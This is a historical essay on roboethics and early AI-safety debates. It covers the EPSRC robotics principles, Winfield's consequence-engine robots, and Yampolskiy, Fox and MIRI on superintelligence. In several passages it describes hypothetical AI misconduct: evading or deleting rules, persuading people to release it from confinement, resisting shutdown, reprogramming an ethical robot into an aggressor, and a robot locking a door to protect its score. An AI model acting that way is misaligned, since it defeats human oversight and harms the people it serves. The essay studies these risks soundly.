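This is a reasonable answer to the Pinocchio principle, but a different species could still be more capable than people. In the same interview, Veruggio again named surpassing human intelligence as one of the aims of robotics. He also said people might have to limit the autonomy of robots that could harm them.

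### The roadmap's safety recommendations

The contributors wanted working groups inside standards committees to study rules for commercial robots. They recommended that:

- operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly;
- hardware and software keys should prevent illegal or inappropriate use;
- a recorder like an aircraft's black box should document the robot's behaviour;
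- robots should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do;
- encryption and passwords should protect private data that the robot needs or collects.

Later rules cover some of these points, though possibly for other reasons. The security measures resemble the cybersecurity requirements that ISO added to its factory robot standard in 2025. A British group proposed a register of robots in 2010. It also mentioned off-switches, but these are cruder than the control Veruggio wanted, which would let an operator reduce a robot's autonomy without necessarily stopping it.

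The black box has been less successful. The British group did not ask for one. Its purpose does appear in the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 principles for beneficial AI from January 2017. The robotics news site Robohub quotes one that would make it possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, but that principle does not require a recorder.

### Five principles for robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on robotics. One host was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main funder of many of the researchers there. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who took part, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials feared the British public might reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food. They told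 participants that this would seriously threaten the economy. Bryson adds that the government also wanted to counter people who had been "promoting fear of robots" in the media, but does not name them. Nobody had asked for a document, but the academics wanted the retreat to produce something tangible.

The EPSRC put the result online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) printed it six years later as *Principles of robotics*. They began with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot must not injure people, must obey them and must protect itself. They asked how a robot could know every way in which a person might come to harm, or obey every order "when even people get confused about what instructions mean". Alignment researchers start from much the same difficulty and try to build machines that cope with it. The British group concluded instead that rules should apply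 to the people who design, sell and use robots. Its five principles are, in short:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
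4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first principle was a compromise. Bryson writes that most of those present had pacifist wishes, but armies were already using robots as weapons. The group decided that opening with a principle everyone knew was false would weaken the other four.

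A robot that looks after a frail person could usefully send medical data to a hospital day and night, but under the second principle its designer has to balance that against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Boden and colleagues also recognised that a robot might learn, or that users might make it do things its designers had not foreseen, but they wrote that one or more people would bear the legal and moral responsibility in every case.

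For the third principle, the group relied on the safety engineers' existing standards, tests and product marks. It also deleted a phrase that would have let makers or owners build self-defence into a robot, such as an electric shock against thieves.

The fourth principle was the hardest to word. A lonely person might become attached to a robot pet, and the manufacturer could then claim the pet had needs that cost the family more money. Bryson's example is an owner who hires a house sitter to keep the robot company. Some roboticists objected that a robot may have to deceive people to comfort them. She replied that they should first show by experiment that a robot could not comfort people honestly, since people become attached to characters in novels without believing they exist.

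The fifth principle comes from comparing robots with cars and dogs. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but dog owners did not have to register. The group thought the car system suited robots better, because an injured person would need to know whom to ask for compensation. It suggested a register or a searchable online licence, and allowed for a designer and a user to share the blame. According to Bryson, some countries had introduced mandatory drone licences of the kind the group recommended by 2016.

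The group added seven messages to roboticists, which show its concern with public opinion. In one, it warned that if roboticists tolerated irresponsible colleagues, everyone might ignore what they told the press, as had already happened to scientists working on genetic modification. In another, it committed roboticists to contacting journalists who publish false stories about robots.

### Bryson's argument about responsibility

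The EURON roadmap had recorded four views of robots, ranging from seeing them as mere machines to seeing them as a new species morally better than people. The British group chose the first and called robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". Bryson defends this choice on the grounds that people could get away with wrongdoing if society treated robots as agents.

Suppose the kitchen robot knocks out the child's tooth, and the manufacturer says that the robot taught itself the movement. If the parents already think of the robot as a member of the family, they may partly accept the excuse and blame the robot. But the robot has no money and cannot change how the next model is built, so the manufacturer avoids paying and has less reason to fix the design. Bryson thinks people are especially likely to make this mistake because they are eager to identify with machines. She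 also thinks companies and governments could exploit the confusion by blaming robots for harm. She wants manufacturers to be just as responsible for a robot as they would be for a car or a power tool.

Bryson also has a more radical argument, which she says the principles do not adopt. Because people own the robots they buy and owning a person is wrong, she argues, manufacturers should never build a robot that is a person, even if they learn how. Doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes.

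Veruggio (2015) held a similar view of responsibility. In a presentation, he described robots as tools that know nothing of their creators' choices, so moral responsibility stays with the creators. He allowed that a robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose its actions could be a moral agent, but he regarded such a robot as hypothetical.

Other philosophers disagreed about what a robot would need to be a moral agent. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a survey of the field, reprints the abstracts of a 2006 journal issue on the subject. In one, John Sullins argues that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person. It would need considerable independence from its programmers, behaviour that people can explain only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and some understanding of its responsibility to others. In another, Peter Asaro places robots on a scale between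 amoral machines and full moral agents, but he still wants the law to prevent people from "unjustly avoiding responsibility for their actions", which is close to Bryson's concern.

Her argument applies even to complex robots. A legislator can hold a company liable for a machine that nobody fully understands, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to test it carefully. The argument is less useful as a guide to preventing harm. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, writing in the same 2006 issue, point out limits to how well anyone can predict or explain what a learning robot will do. A manufacturer can be fully responsible for a robot and still not know how to stop it from causing harm. Compensation is also less adequate as a remedy for a catastrophe than for a minor injury such as a broken tooth.

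### Criticism of the principles

In April 2016 Britain's society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the workshop received 14 commentaries and that participants voted on 14 proposed changes or additions. They say nine passed by majority vote, but the percentages they give show only seven majorities. Participants agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending.

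Tony Prescott, who chaired the workshop, objected to the word "tools". *Robots are not just tools* (2017) criticises the British group for assuming too easily that people know the limits of future robots. Bryson answers that people will still have made those robots, however capable they become. This supports her view of responsibility but does not show that the robots will do what their makers want. Boden and colleagues described robots as tools "designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify". Someone worried about alignment could accept that description and find it alarming, because people often specify their goals badly.

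Boddington (2016) argues in *ESPCR Principles of Robotics* that safety depends on how people define a robot's task, which may be hard to identify when the robot is one part of a complex system. A product that passes its tests may therefore be unsafe where people use it. ISO's committee reached a similar conclusion about factory arms when it dropped the term "collaborative robot" and assessed each application instead.

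Michael Szollosy's objection is more philosophical. In *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), he argues that the principles failed to last because the group didn't adequately understand what it means to be human. "Failed" seems too strong, since British standards writers had used the principles only a year earlier.

### Leaving out distant risks

That standard, BS 8611, is probably the best argument for concentrating on the near future. It is a guide to the ethical design of robots, published in April 2016. Boden and colleagues say that it incorporates the principles. In another blog post, Bryson (2016) says only that they heavily influenced it, and gives much of the credit to Alan Winfield, who co-wrote the principles and also experimented with robots that follow ethical rules. The ethical hazards listed in the standard include deception and anthropomorphism, or treating machines as human.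 Designers can check for these much as they check for places where a robot arm might crush a hand, whereas nobody in 2010 could have written a comparable test for a superintelligence.

The short horizon also helped roboethicists work with established institutions such as the IEEE and the research councils. The European Parliament later drew on roboethics too. The effect on public trust is less clear. The public did not reject robots on the scale that it had rejected genetically modified food, but there is no good evidence that the principles prevented this. In 2017, Prescott and Szollosy still thought that researchers were "playing a game of catch-up" with stories about Frankenstein and the Terminator.

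Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, who were concerned with the long-term future of AI, cited the principles in their 2015 research agenda for "robust and beneficial" AI, according to Boden and colleagues. But the principles contained little guidance on keeping control of a highly capable system.

The roadmap's forecast about robot consciousness held up, as it was no closer to being a practical problem by 2016. But the debate about powerful AI arrived before the ten years were over. Prescott and Szollosy recall that in 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates expressed fears about AI, some of them existential, and that more than 8,000 people had since signed an open letter on developing AI for humanity's benefit. The roadmap and the principles contained almost nothing to help a roboticist judge whether those fears were reasonable.

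The roadmap's contributors had also endorsed the precautionary principle, which holds that people should act against a threat to health or the environment even before science has fully established its causes. That principle could have justified looking further ahead. The contributors added that precaution should not paralyse research, but they could have asked someone to study the loss of human control without breaching that limit, since a study would have cost little and stopped nobody's work.

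An anonymous reader made a similar suggestion in the comments on Bryson's post. The reader worried that developers might gradually build systems that would make the principles unenforceable, and so asked for guidance on how any learning system should behave. Bryson replied that the principles concerned "the immediate present and policy". She said she had never disputed the logic of Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. She objected only to the idea that it would not apply until some new technology arrived, because governments and corporations already caused the same problem. The reader agreed that the problems were already present, but still hoped a future version of the principles would put "a visible stop marker on certain lines of development".

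Bryson's comparison is useful because a company can also pursue a narrow goal in ways that harm other people. But courts, regulators and elections already restrain companies and governments, however imperfectly. The British group did not say how anyone would restrain a machine more capable than the people responsible for it. Safety engineers had not addressed the question either, so it was left mainly to researchers outside both fields, few of whom had built a robot.

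## Robots given ethical rules, and why AI-risk writers rejected them

Researchers in machine ethics want robots to choose their actions partly on moral grounds, an aim Veruggio and Operto had considered premature. *Moral Machines* (2008), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, was the first book to map the field. In a published talk about the book, Wallach (2010) argued that designers could no longer predict how complex systems would behave in new situations. He wanted engineers to extend their concern with safety and have machines make explicit ethical decisions, at first in very limited areas.

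Wallach and Allen described two main ways of making a machine behave ethically. In a top-down design, a programmer turns a moral theory or a set of rules, such as Asimov's laws, into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour, much as a child does. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought their approach owed more to philosophy than to engineering. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) still knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into a physical robot, one by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson and the other by Alan Winfield's group in Bristol.

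### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield, who had co-written the British principles of robotics, wanted a robot to predict the results of its actions before it moved. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that does this a consequence engine. It is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs while the robot is moving. The robot's ordinary controller could drive it without the engine, which only influences the choice of action. The engine repeats four steps:

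1. It lists the actions the robot could take next.
2. It simulates each action, together with the expected movement of any person nearby.
3. It rates the danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It applies an ethical rule to the ratings and passes the result to the controller.

In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
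|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's danger ratings are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot turns right and bumps into the person, although standing still would have been safer for the robot. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

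Much of the moral judgement is in the numbers, which a programmer has to supply. A 4 for a collision may be fair for a small, slow robot, but a blow from a factory arm could kill, and a safety engineer would be unlikely to let such a machine decide to hit someone. The rule also ignores how much the robot gives up. The robot would drive into the hole even if that only lowered the person's danger from 4 to 3.

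### Experiments with a hole

Winfield's team tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots designed for teaching. Robot A had a consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. The hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in the half second between updates it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

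When robot A was alone, it reached its goal without entering the hole. In the next trial, robot H drove straight at the hole. Robot A left its route and got in the way, and H's obstacle avoidance turned H aside. This worked every time, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

Winfield (2014) recalls in a blog post that by then the team wanted to report more than that the robot worked, so it added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, robot A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but the videos showed it setting off towards one robot, then turning towards the other and arriving too late for either, which Winfield calls dithering. The engine chose again every half second and kept no record of its last choice. When robot A succeeded, it was because small differences in position or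 timing had made the engine detect one danger before the other.

The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but thought ethicists rather than engineers should choose it. That is a good reason not to rank people, but it does not justify the 14 runs in which robot A saved nobody. If A had stuck with its first choice, it would probably have saved one robot in most of those runs, and nobody would have had to decide whose life mattered more. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already given his fictional robots a random factor for breaking exact ties.

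The experiments also made prediction unusually easy. Cameras tracked every robot, the software gave robot A the hole's location, and the stand-ins moved in nearly straight lines. A kitchen robot would have to identify dangerous objects itself and predict where a child was about to run.

Winfield returned to the robot in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that it could consider the consequences of an action, which are one kind of moral consideration, but could not necessarily choose the right action all things considered. Winfield called it "an ethical zombie" because it had to follow its rules and could not justify what it did. The next version, in *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), added an "Ethical Layer" to a humanoid robot. In four experiments, the humanoid kept a second one, again standing in for a person,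 from harm.

### From helper to aggressor

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then looked at how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it was meant to help. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) imagines a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and points to the right cup.

The laboratory setup used two 60 cm humanoid Nao robots. A red one played the person and a blue one played the assistant. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, and only the assistant had been told which one was correct. About once a second, the assistant compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted the person's choice from the direction the red robot was walking, and assumed the person would follow its advice.

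The assistant then calculated a value for where each robot would end up:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the incorrect button. A robot standing on that button has a value of about 0.08, and one standing a metre away has a value of almost 1. A single line of code determined what the assistant did with these values:

- As a helper, it maximised the person's value.
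- As a competitor, it maximised its own value.
- As an aggressor, it maximised minus the person's value.

Suppose the person is walking towards the correct button. If the assistant does nothing, the person's value will be almost 1. If it points to the incorrect button, the person will turn round and end up with 0.08, so the helper does nothing. For the aggressor, doing nothing is worth about −1 and pointing to the incorrect button about −0.08, so it points to the incorrect button. The competitor walks to the correct button and blocks the person's way. When the person starts towards the incorrect button, the helper points out the correct one, the competitor takes the correct one for itself, and the aggressor does nothing.

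Vanderelst and Winfield present three runs for each condition and call the result hardly surprising. Their experiment shows that a robot can use the same predictions to help or to harm, which is a small, hand-built example of what Häggström calls the orthogonality thesis. It does not measure how easily a robot could mislead real people, because the red robot always obeyed the pointing arm.

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws prevented misuse, but in their 2018 paper they expressed "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They worried that manufacturers might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, and that owners or technicians might choose bad settings. Their greatest fear was that hackers could change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of cars and turn them into weapons.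 Encryption would help, but it would not stop someone who had stolen the keys.

They argue that safety-critical robots are probably better off without explicit ethics. To help people ethically, a robot needs to predict people's actions and wishes. Anyone who can change the robot's aim can use those predictions against people, and engineers cannot guarantee that nobody will change it.

The premises are convincing, but the conclusion also depends on how much harm ethical rules would prevent, which they did not estimate. They acknowledge that hackers can attack ordinary driverless cars too, but argue that those are much harder to turn into weapons. They have no evidence for this comparison because they tested only robots with an Ethical Layer. Even without ethical rules, a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, so removing the rules would leave much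 of the dangerous capability in place.

The safety engineers' measures would address part of the problem. A checksum like those in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 could reveal that somebody had changed the line of code, and a separate speed limit would still apply after the change. But the aggressor in the shell game only pointed to the wrong button, and a robot that misled a person this way could pass every test of force and speed.

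### Friendly AI and the AAAI panel

Writers on catastrophic risk rejected ethical rules for robots several years before Winfield's experiments. Many were connected with the Singularity Institute, an American organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning machines whose main goal would be human welfare, correctly defined.

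Wallach and Allen discussed Friendly AI in the first section of the last chapter of *Moral Machines*. They were impatient with such subjects in the chapter's introduction, where they compared the few articles on giving machines moral faculties with "the flood of writing addressing speculative future scenarios". Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2009) called Wallach and Allen complacent about superhuman AI. They later acknowledged criticism of this kind and said they would welcome more collaboration. Allen remained a sceptic, objecting in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that many people who expected a singularity simply assumed that intelligence was a kind of computation.

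Wallach later told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that, in machine ethics, he had mainly been thinking about basic procedures for machines that met situations their designers had not foreseen. He said the Singularity Institute presumed a very high level of intelligence and asked how to align such a system's values with people's. This difference explains much of the disagreement, since a rule that helps an e-puck robot might be useless for a superintelligence.

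The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, considered both subjects in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including well-known roboticists such as Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, as well as Margaret Boden, who later co-wrote the British principles. Three other participants, Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears, had each written about versions of Asimov's laws for software. The panel held discussions by email and telephone for months before meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

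*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that panel members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems. Members also wanted more research on how to verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Like roboethicists, another subgroup discussed who would be liable for an autonomous system's mistakes and what it would mean for machines to display feelings they did not have.

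At the panel, established AI researchers assessed the concerns of both outlooks largely without the people who held them. Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked on their blog that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. The list of participants also does not include Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's main writer on Friendly AI.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing, but this part of the panel's reasoning soon went out of date. In a later presentation, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Horvitz (2014) traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running review of the field, back to the panel.

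### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

In October 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented a conference paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, and called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in its subtitle. He wrote that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, were misguided. He proposed a new science of safety engineering for AI, and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while they improved themselves.

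Yampolskiy expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, complain that most work on machine ethics merely debates which human school of ethics to program. Their argument against rules runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system with human-level abilities will probably improve itself until it is far more capable than people.
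2. No set of rules covers every situation, and rules can interact in ways that create loopholes.
3. A system more intelligent than the authors of its rules can get round them.
4. Threats and rewards will not restrain it, because it can resist punishment and does not need people's help.
5. Rules therefore cannot make it safe. Its designers have to give it goals that reflect the full range of human values, and those goals must survive every improvement.

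Yampolskiy and Fox appeal to a "general consensus" for the second premise, but the only source they cite for it is another paper by Yampolskiy. The premise is still plausible, because Winfield's short rule already had a gap when two robots were in danger.

The third premise shows only that a system could evade its rules. To actually do so, the system would also need an aim that the rules obstruct. In Winfield's robot, the rule helps select the action, and no other part of the program favors actions that break it. A learning robot might be different, because training could reward the kitchen robot for keeping the child out in some way that a rule against locking doors did not cover.

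The economist Robin Hanson had disagreed with the fourth premise. He thought people should mainly want robots to obey the law, and hoped that robots that used law to keep the peace among themselves would respect human property under the same law. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a single system more powerful than the state would have no reason to obey. Their reply is persuasive for one dominant system, but several systems of similar strength might need laws among themselves, although nothing would guarantee that those laws protected people.

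Even if all four premises are true, people could decline to build such a system. Yampolskiy and Fox consider this possibility and propose review boards, like those for medical research, that could restrict or ban work that might lead to general AI. They do not object to narrow AI, such as programs that sort mail, which they say poses no existential risk. Winfield's e-pucks would presumably count as narrow, so the argument gives no reason to object to them, although the subtitle of Yampolskiy's 2011 paper made a much broader claim.

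Yampolskiy and Fox's view of robot rights was close to Bryson's. They wanted people to build intelligent machines as tools, without human desires or the capacity to suffer, and preferably without a very human appearance.

### Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI kept the term machine ethics but argued that every familiar version of it would fail in a very powerful machine. They imagine a genie that has almost unlimited power and takes its instructions literally. In fifty years it will return and enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

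If people told a genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If they told it to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If it had to satisfy people's desires, the easiest way might be to rewire their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules would not help much. If programmers added a rule outside the machine's goals, the machine would treat it as an obstacle and could delete it or build another machine without it. If programmers wrote "do not harm humans" into the goals, they would have to define both "harm" and "humans". They could instead let the machine learn ethics from examples, but it might learn the wrong pattern. As an example, Muehlhauser and Helm cite a much-repeated story, possibly a legend, in which a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks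 learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead.

AI-risk writers argue that giving a superintelligence any moral theory proposed so far would be disastrous, because it would be too powerful to correct and would follow its stated goal literally. They think people would hate the results of every one of these theories if a machine applied it without limit.

Winfield's rule gives some support to the claim about unlimited application. A robot that looks 10 seconds ahead and chooses, from 30 possible actions, the one least dangerous to a person will steer that person away from a hole. A machine that could take any action and look decades ahead might apply the same rule by confining everyone to a padded room, since people who move around freely have accidents. Muehlhauser and Helm admit, however, that they have not shown that every theory fails. They list more than a dozen they did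 not examine and invite readers to try them.

The assumption that a machine would take its instructions literally has held up less well. AI-risk writers had in mind a future machine with an explicit formula for the value of every state of the world, whereas today's language models learn from text and often work out what a vague instruction means. Some developers now write constitutions for robots in ordinary language. But a machine that understands people's moral judgements well enough to predict them correctly still may not act on them, as Yampolskiy and Fox pointed out.

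Muehlhauser and Helm recommended working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought their values through. They took the best-known version of this idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", from Yudkowsky. They left open whose values to use, how to calculate the result and how far different people's values would converge. An engineer could not have built a robot from this proposal, and it required answering harder moral questions than any Winfield had left to the ethicists.

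### How much safety engineering was in it?

Yampolskiy and Fox took little but the name from the engineers who made factory robots safe. They cite no safety standards and nothing on hazard analysis. The closest link is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified. They cite work on this by Diana Spears, who had been on the AAAI panel.

Some of Yampolskiy and Fox's ideas resemble a factory's safeguards. They discuss keeping an AI system in sealed hardware, much as a fence separates a robot from workers, and asking it only questions whose answers could do little harm. For example, a scientist who had found two possible cures for cancer could ask which to test first. The system would reply with one bit of information per option, and a wrong answer would only delay the cure. They call confinement a stopgap, because a superintelligence might persuade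 someone to release it. They prefer a system with safe goals, just as ISO 12100 puts safe design ahead of guards.

They differ most in how they treat failure. Safety engineers expect parts to break and provide backups. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted proof that a system would stay safe through thousands of generations of self-improvement, and warned that a single bug would invalidate the proof. They also acknowledged that such a proof might be impossible. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own soundness, so a machine might be unable to prove that a successor using the same logic was safe.

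They left out the engineers' measurements, which is partly excusable because nobody in 2012 had a superintelligence to test. But they could still have asked, as the engineers did, what each protection would do if another failed. Their confinement plan used several layers, including expert review of the questions, but they did not analyse how those layers might fail together.

MIRI later drew on more established engineering. Its August 2014 post on the groundwork for AI safety engineering used research into testing autonomous systems (MIRI 2014). The post's example was a Mars rover, which has to make irreversible decisions by itself because people on Earth cannot steer it directly. The post quotes specialists who thought it was becoming impossible to test such machines fully, a problem that makers of learning robots also faced.

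## Roboticists answer the superintelligence argument, 2014 to 2023

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the argument for catastrophic risk to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings that year. Several well-known roboticists replied that the danger was imaginary or centuries away. They had spent their careers trying to get machines to do things that a small child does easily, and they doubted that machines would soon outwit people.

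### Brooks and the Roomba

In 2000, Rodney Brooks told journalists that people would stay ahead of robots by merging with them. He gave a different answer in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), an essay he wrote while running Rethink Robotics, a maker of factory robots. His previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba robot vacuum.

Brooks told worried readers to relax, arguing that recent advances covered only one part of intelligence. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, could teach a machine to pick out pictures of cats, but not what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It also gave the machine no aims of its own. An evil machine would need to intend harm and to understand human goals, motives and behaviour, and Brooks saw no sign of either.

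He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot then in use. It starts work on a schedule, slows down near obstacles, checks for stairs in three independent ways, and circles over a spot when its acoustic sensors pick up dirt. But it does not know that humans exist. It treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognise people as a special category. Nor does it know that houses exist or that its job is to clean them. Rethink's robot Baxter stopped when it bumped into someone, but it could not connect that person with the one who had trained it.

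Brooks said nobody was really trying to give a robot the knowledge of a program like IBM's Watson, which answered questions in ordinary language, because researchers had made little progress on linking symbols to things in the world. He argued that faster computers alone would not solve this. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but researchers had only recently got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they had needed new mathematics to do it.

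Brooks concluded that to succeed, a malevolent AI would have to understand the world directly, have better hands or tools than ours, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He thought this would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

This accurately described household robots in 2014, and it came from someone who had sold millions of them. But the Roomba is an odd example, because a machine can hurt people without knowing they exist. None of the factory deaths since 1979 required the robot to know that anyone was there, and the kitchen robot that locks the door to protect its score needs no ill will to harm the child.

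Brooks's argument is stronger on his other condition, an understanding of people. To stop people from switching it off, a machine would have to predict what they would do, and no robot of the time could do that outside a simple experiment.

### Winfield and the burden of proof

Two months before Brooks's essay, Alan Winfield accused people who worried about superintelligence of "privileging the hypothesis", the fallacy of giving one possibility special attention before there is enough evidence to single it out. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) asked readers to imagine that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within a century. After hearing enough stories about how people might misuse it, readers would want to stop all research on the subject and forget about climate change. Winfield thought fear of superintelligence was already drawing attention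 away from climate change and bioterrorism.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Well-tested physics gives us reason to think that nothing can travel faster than light, but we have no similar reason to think that human-level intelligence is impossible, since human brains already have it. Brooks believed that general AI was possible in principle, and said he would never have entered the field otherwise. Winfield's point about attention does not depend on the analogy, but it requires an estimate of how likely each danger is and how much an extra researcher could do about it, which the analogy does not provide.

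Olle Häggström had a similar dispute in Gothenburg with two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who gave a seminar attacking his book and Bostrom's. They considered the subject a useless distraction. Häggström (2017) objected to treating one hypothesis about superintelligence as the default and requiring evidence only from the other side. This seems right, because "superintelligence will be harmless" and "superintelligence will not arrive for centuries" are also claims about the future that need supporting reasons.

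Winfield wrote *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014) in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that they would be. Three years later, at a competition for emergency robots in Italy, he said that could take hundreds of years. According to euRobotics' *Robots not smarter than humans for centuries says robot expert Alan Winfield*, his main reason was that nobody knows how human intelligence works, let alone creativity or empathy. He thought building an artificial version was probably about as hard as building a warp drive.

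Winfield had also seen the press exaggerate fears about robots. In *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (Robohub, 2017), his opening statement in a debate at the British Academy, he recalls a journalist who telephoned him in 2009 about the AAAI's plans to discuss robot ethics. They agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made a rather dull story. That Sunday the headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days on the radio denying it.

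In the debate he called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy, suitable for conversation in a pub. He wanted robots to be engineered for safety the way washing machines and aircraft are, and he wanted an accident investigation branch for driverless cars. He also worried about the AI systems that already decided on loan applications, and about who would share in the wealth that robots create. These are sensible proposals for machines that people can inspect and improve after an accident, but Bostrom was concerned about a machine that might not leave people able to do so.

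### The replies from MIRI and Stuart Russell

In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to both Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book. Its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, praises Brooks for correcting myths about current AI but complains that he hardly engaged with Bostrom. It also addresses three confusions.

The first distinction is between present and future AI. Brooks assumed that people were worried because they overrated recent progress in deep learning. MIRI replied that Bostrom's institute studied dangers on a scale of centuries, and that he probably wouldn't lose interest if he learned that general AI was 50 years away. It added that nobody was asking whether Roombas could take over the world.

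The second distinction is between how severe a danger is and how soon it will arrive. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that AI could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2050. Bostrom thought these researchers put too little probability on later dates. He and MIRI still wanted people to start safety work early, because making such a system safe might take longer than making it work. The danger would remain even if general AI were 200 years away, if safe general AI were 250 years away.

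Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else. He concluded that everyone was guessing but still made a confident prediction of his own, an inconsistency that Sotala pointed out in a comment on the essay. If nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, it might come soon or much later, and neither Brooks nor Kurzweil had grounds for much confidence. MIRI compared the situation with 1850, when people had good reason to doubt that anyone would soon build an aeroplane but no reason to say that it would take centuries.

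The third confusion is between danger and malice. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The software was good at trading and caused the loss without malice, by doing something its programmers had not intended. Searle had argued that computers cannot have real motives because they are not conscious. MIRI replied that Bostrom's argument does not require consciousness. A person trapped on a giant chessboard with a chess computer controlling the pieces would care which moves it made, whether or not the computer was conscious.

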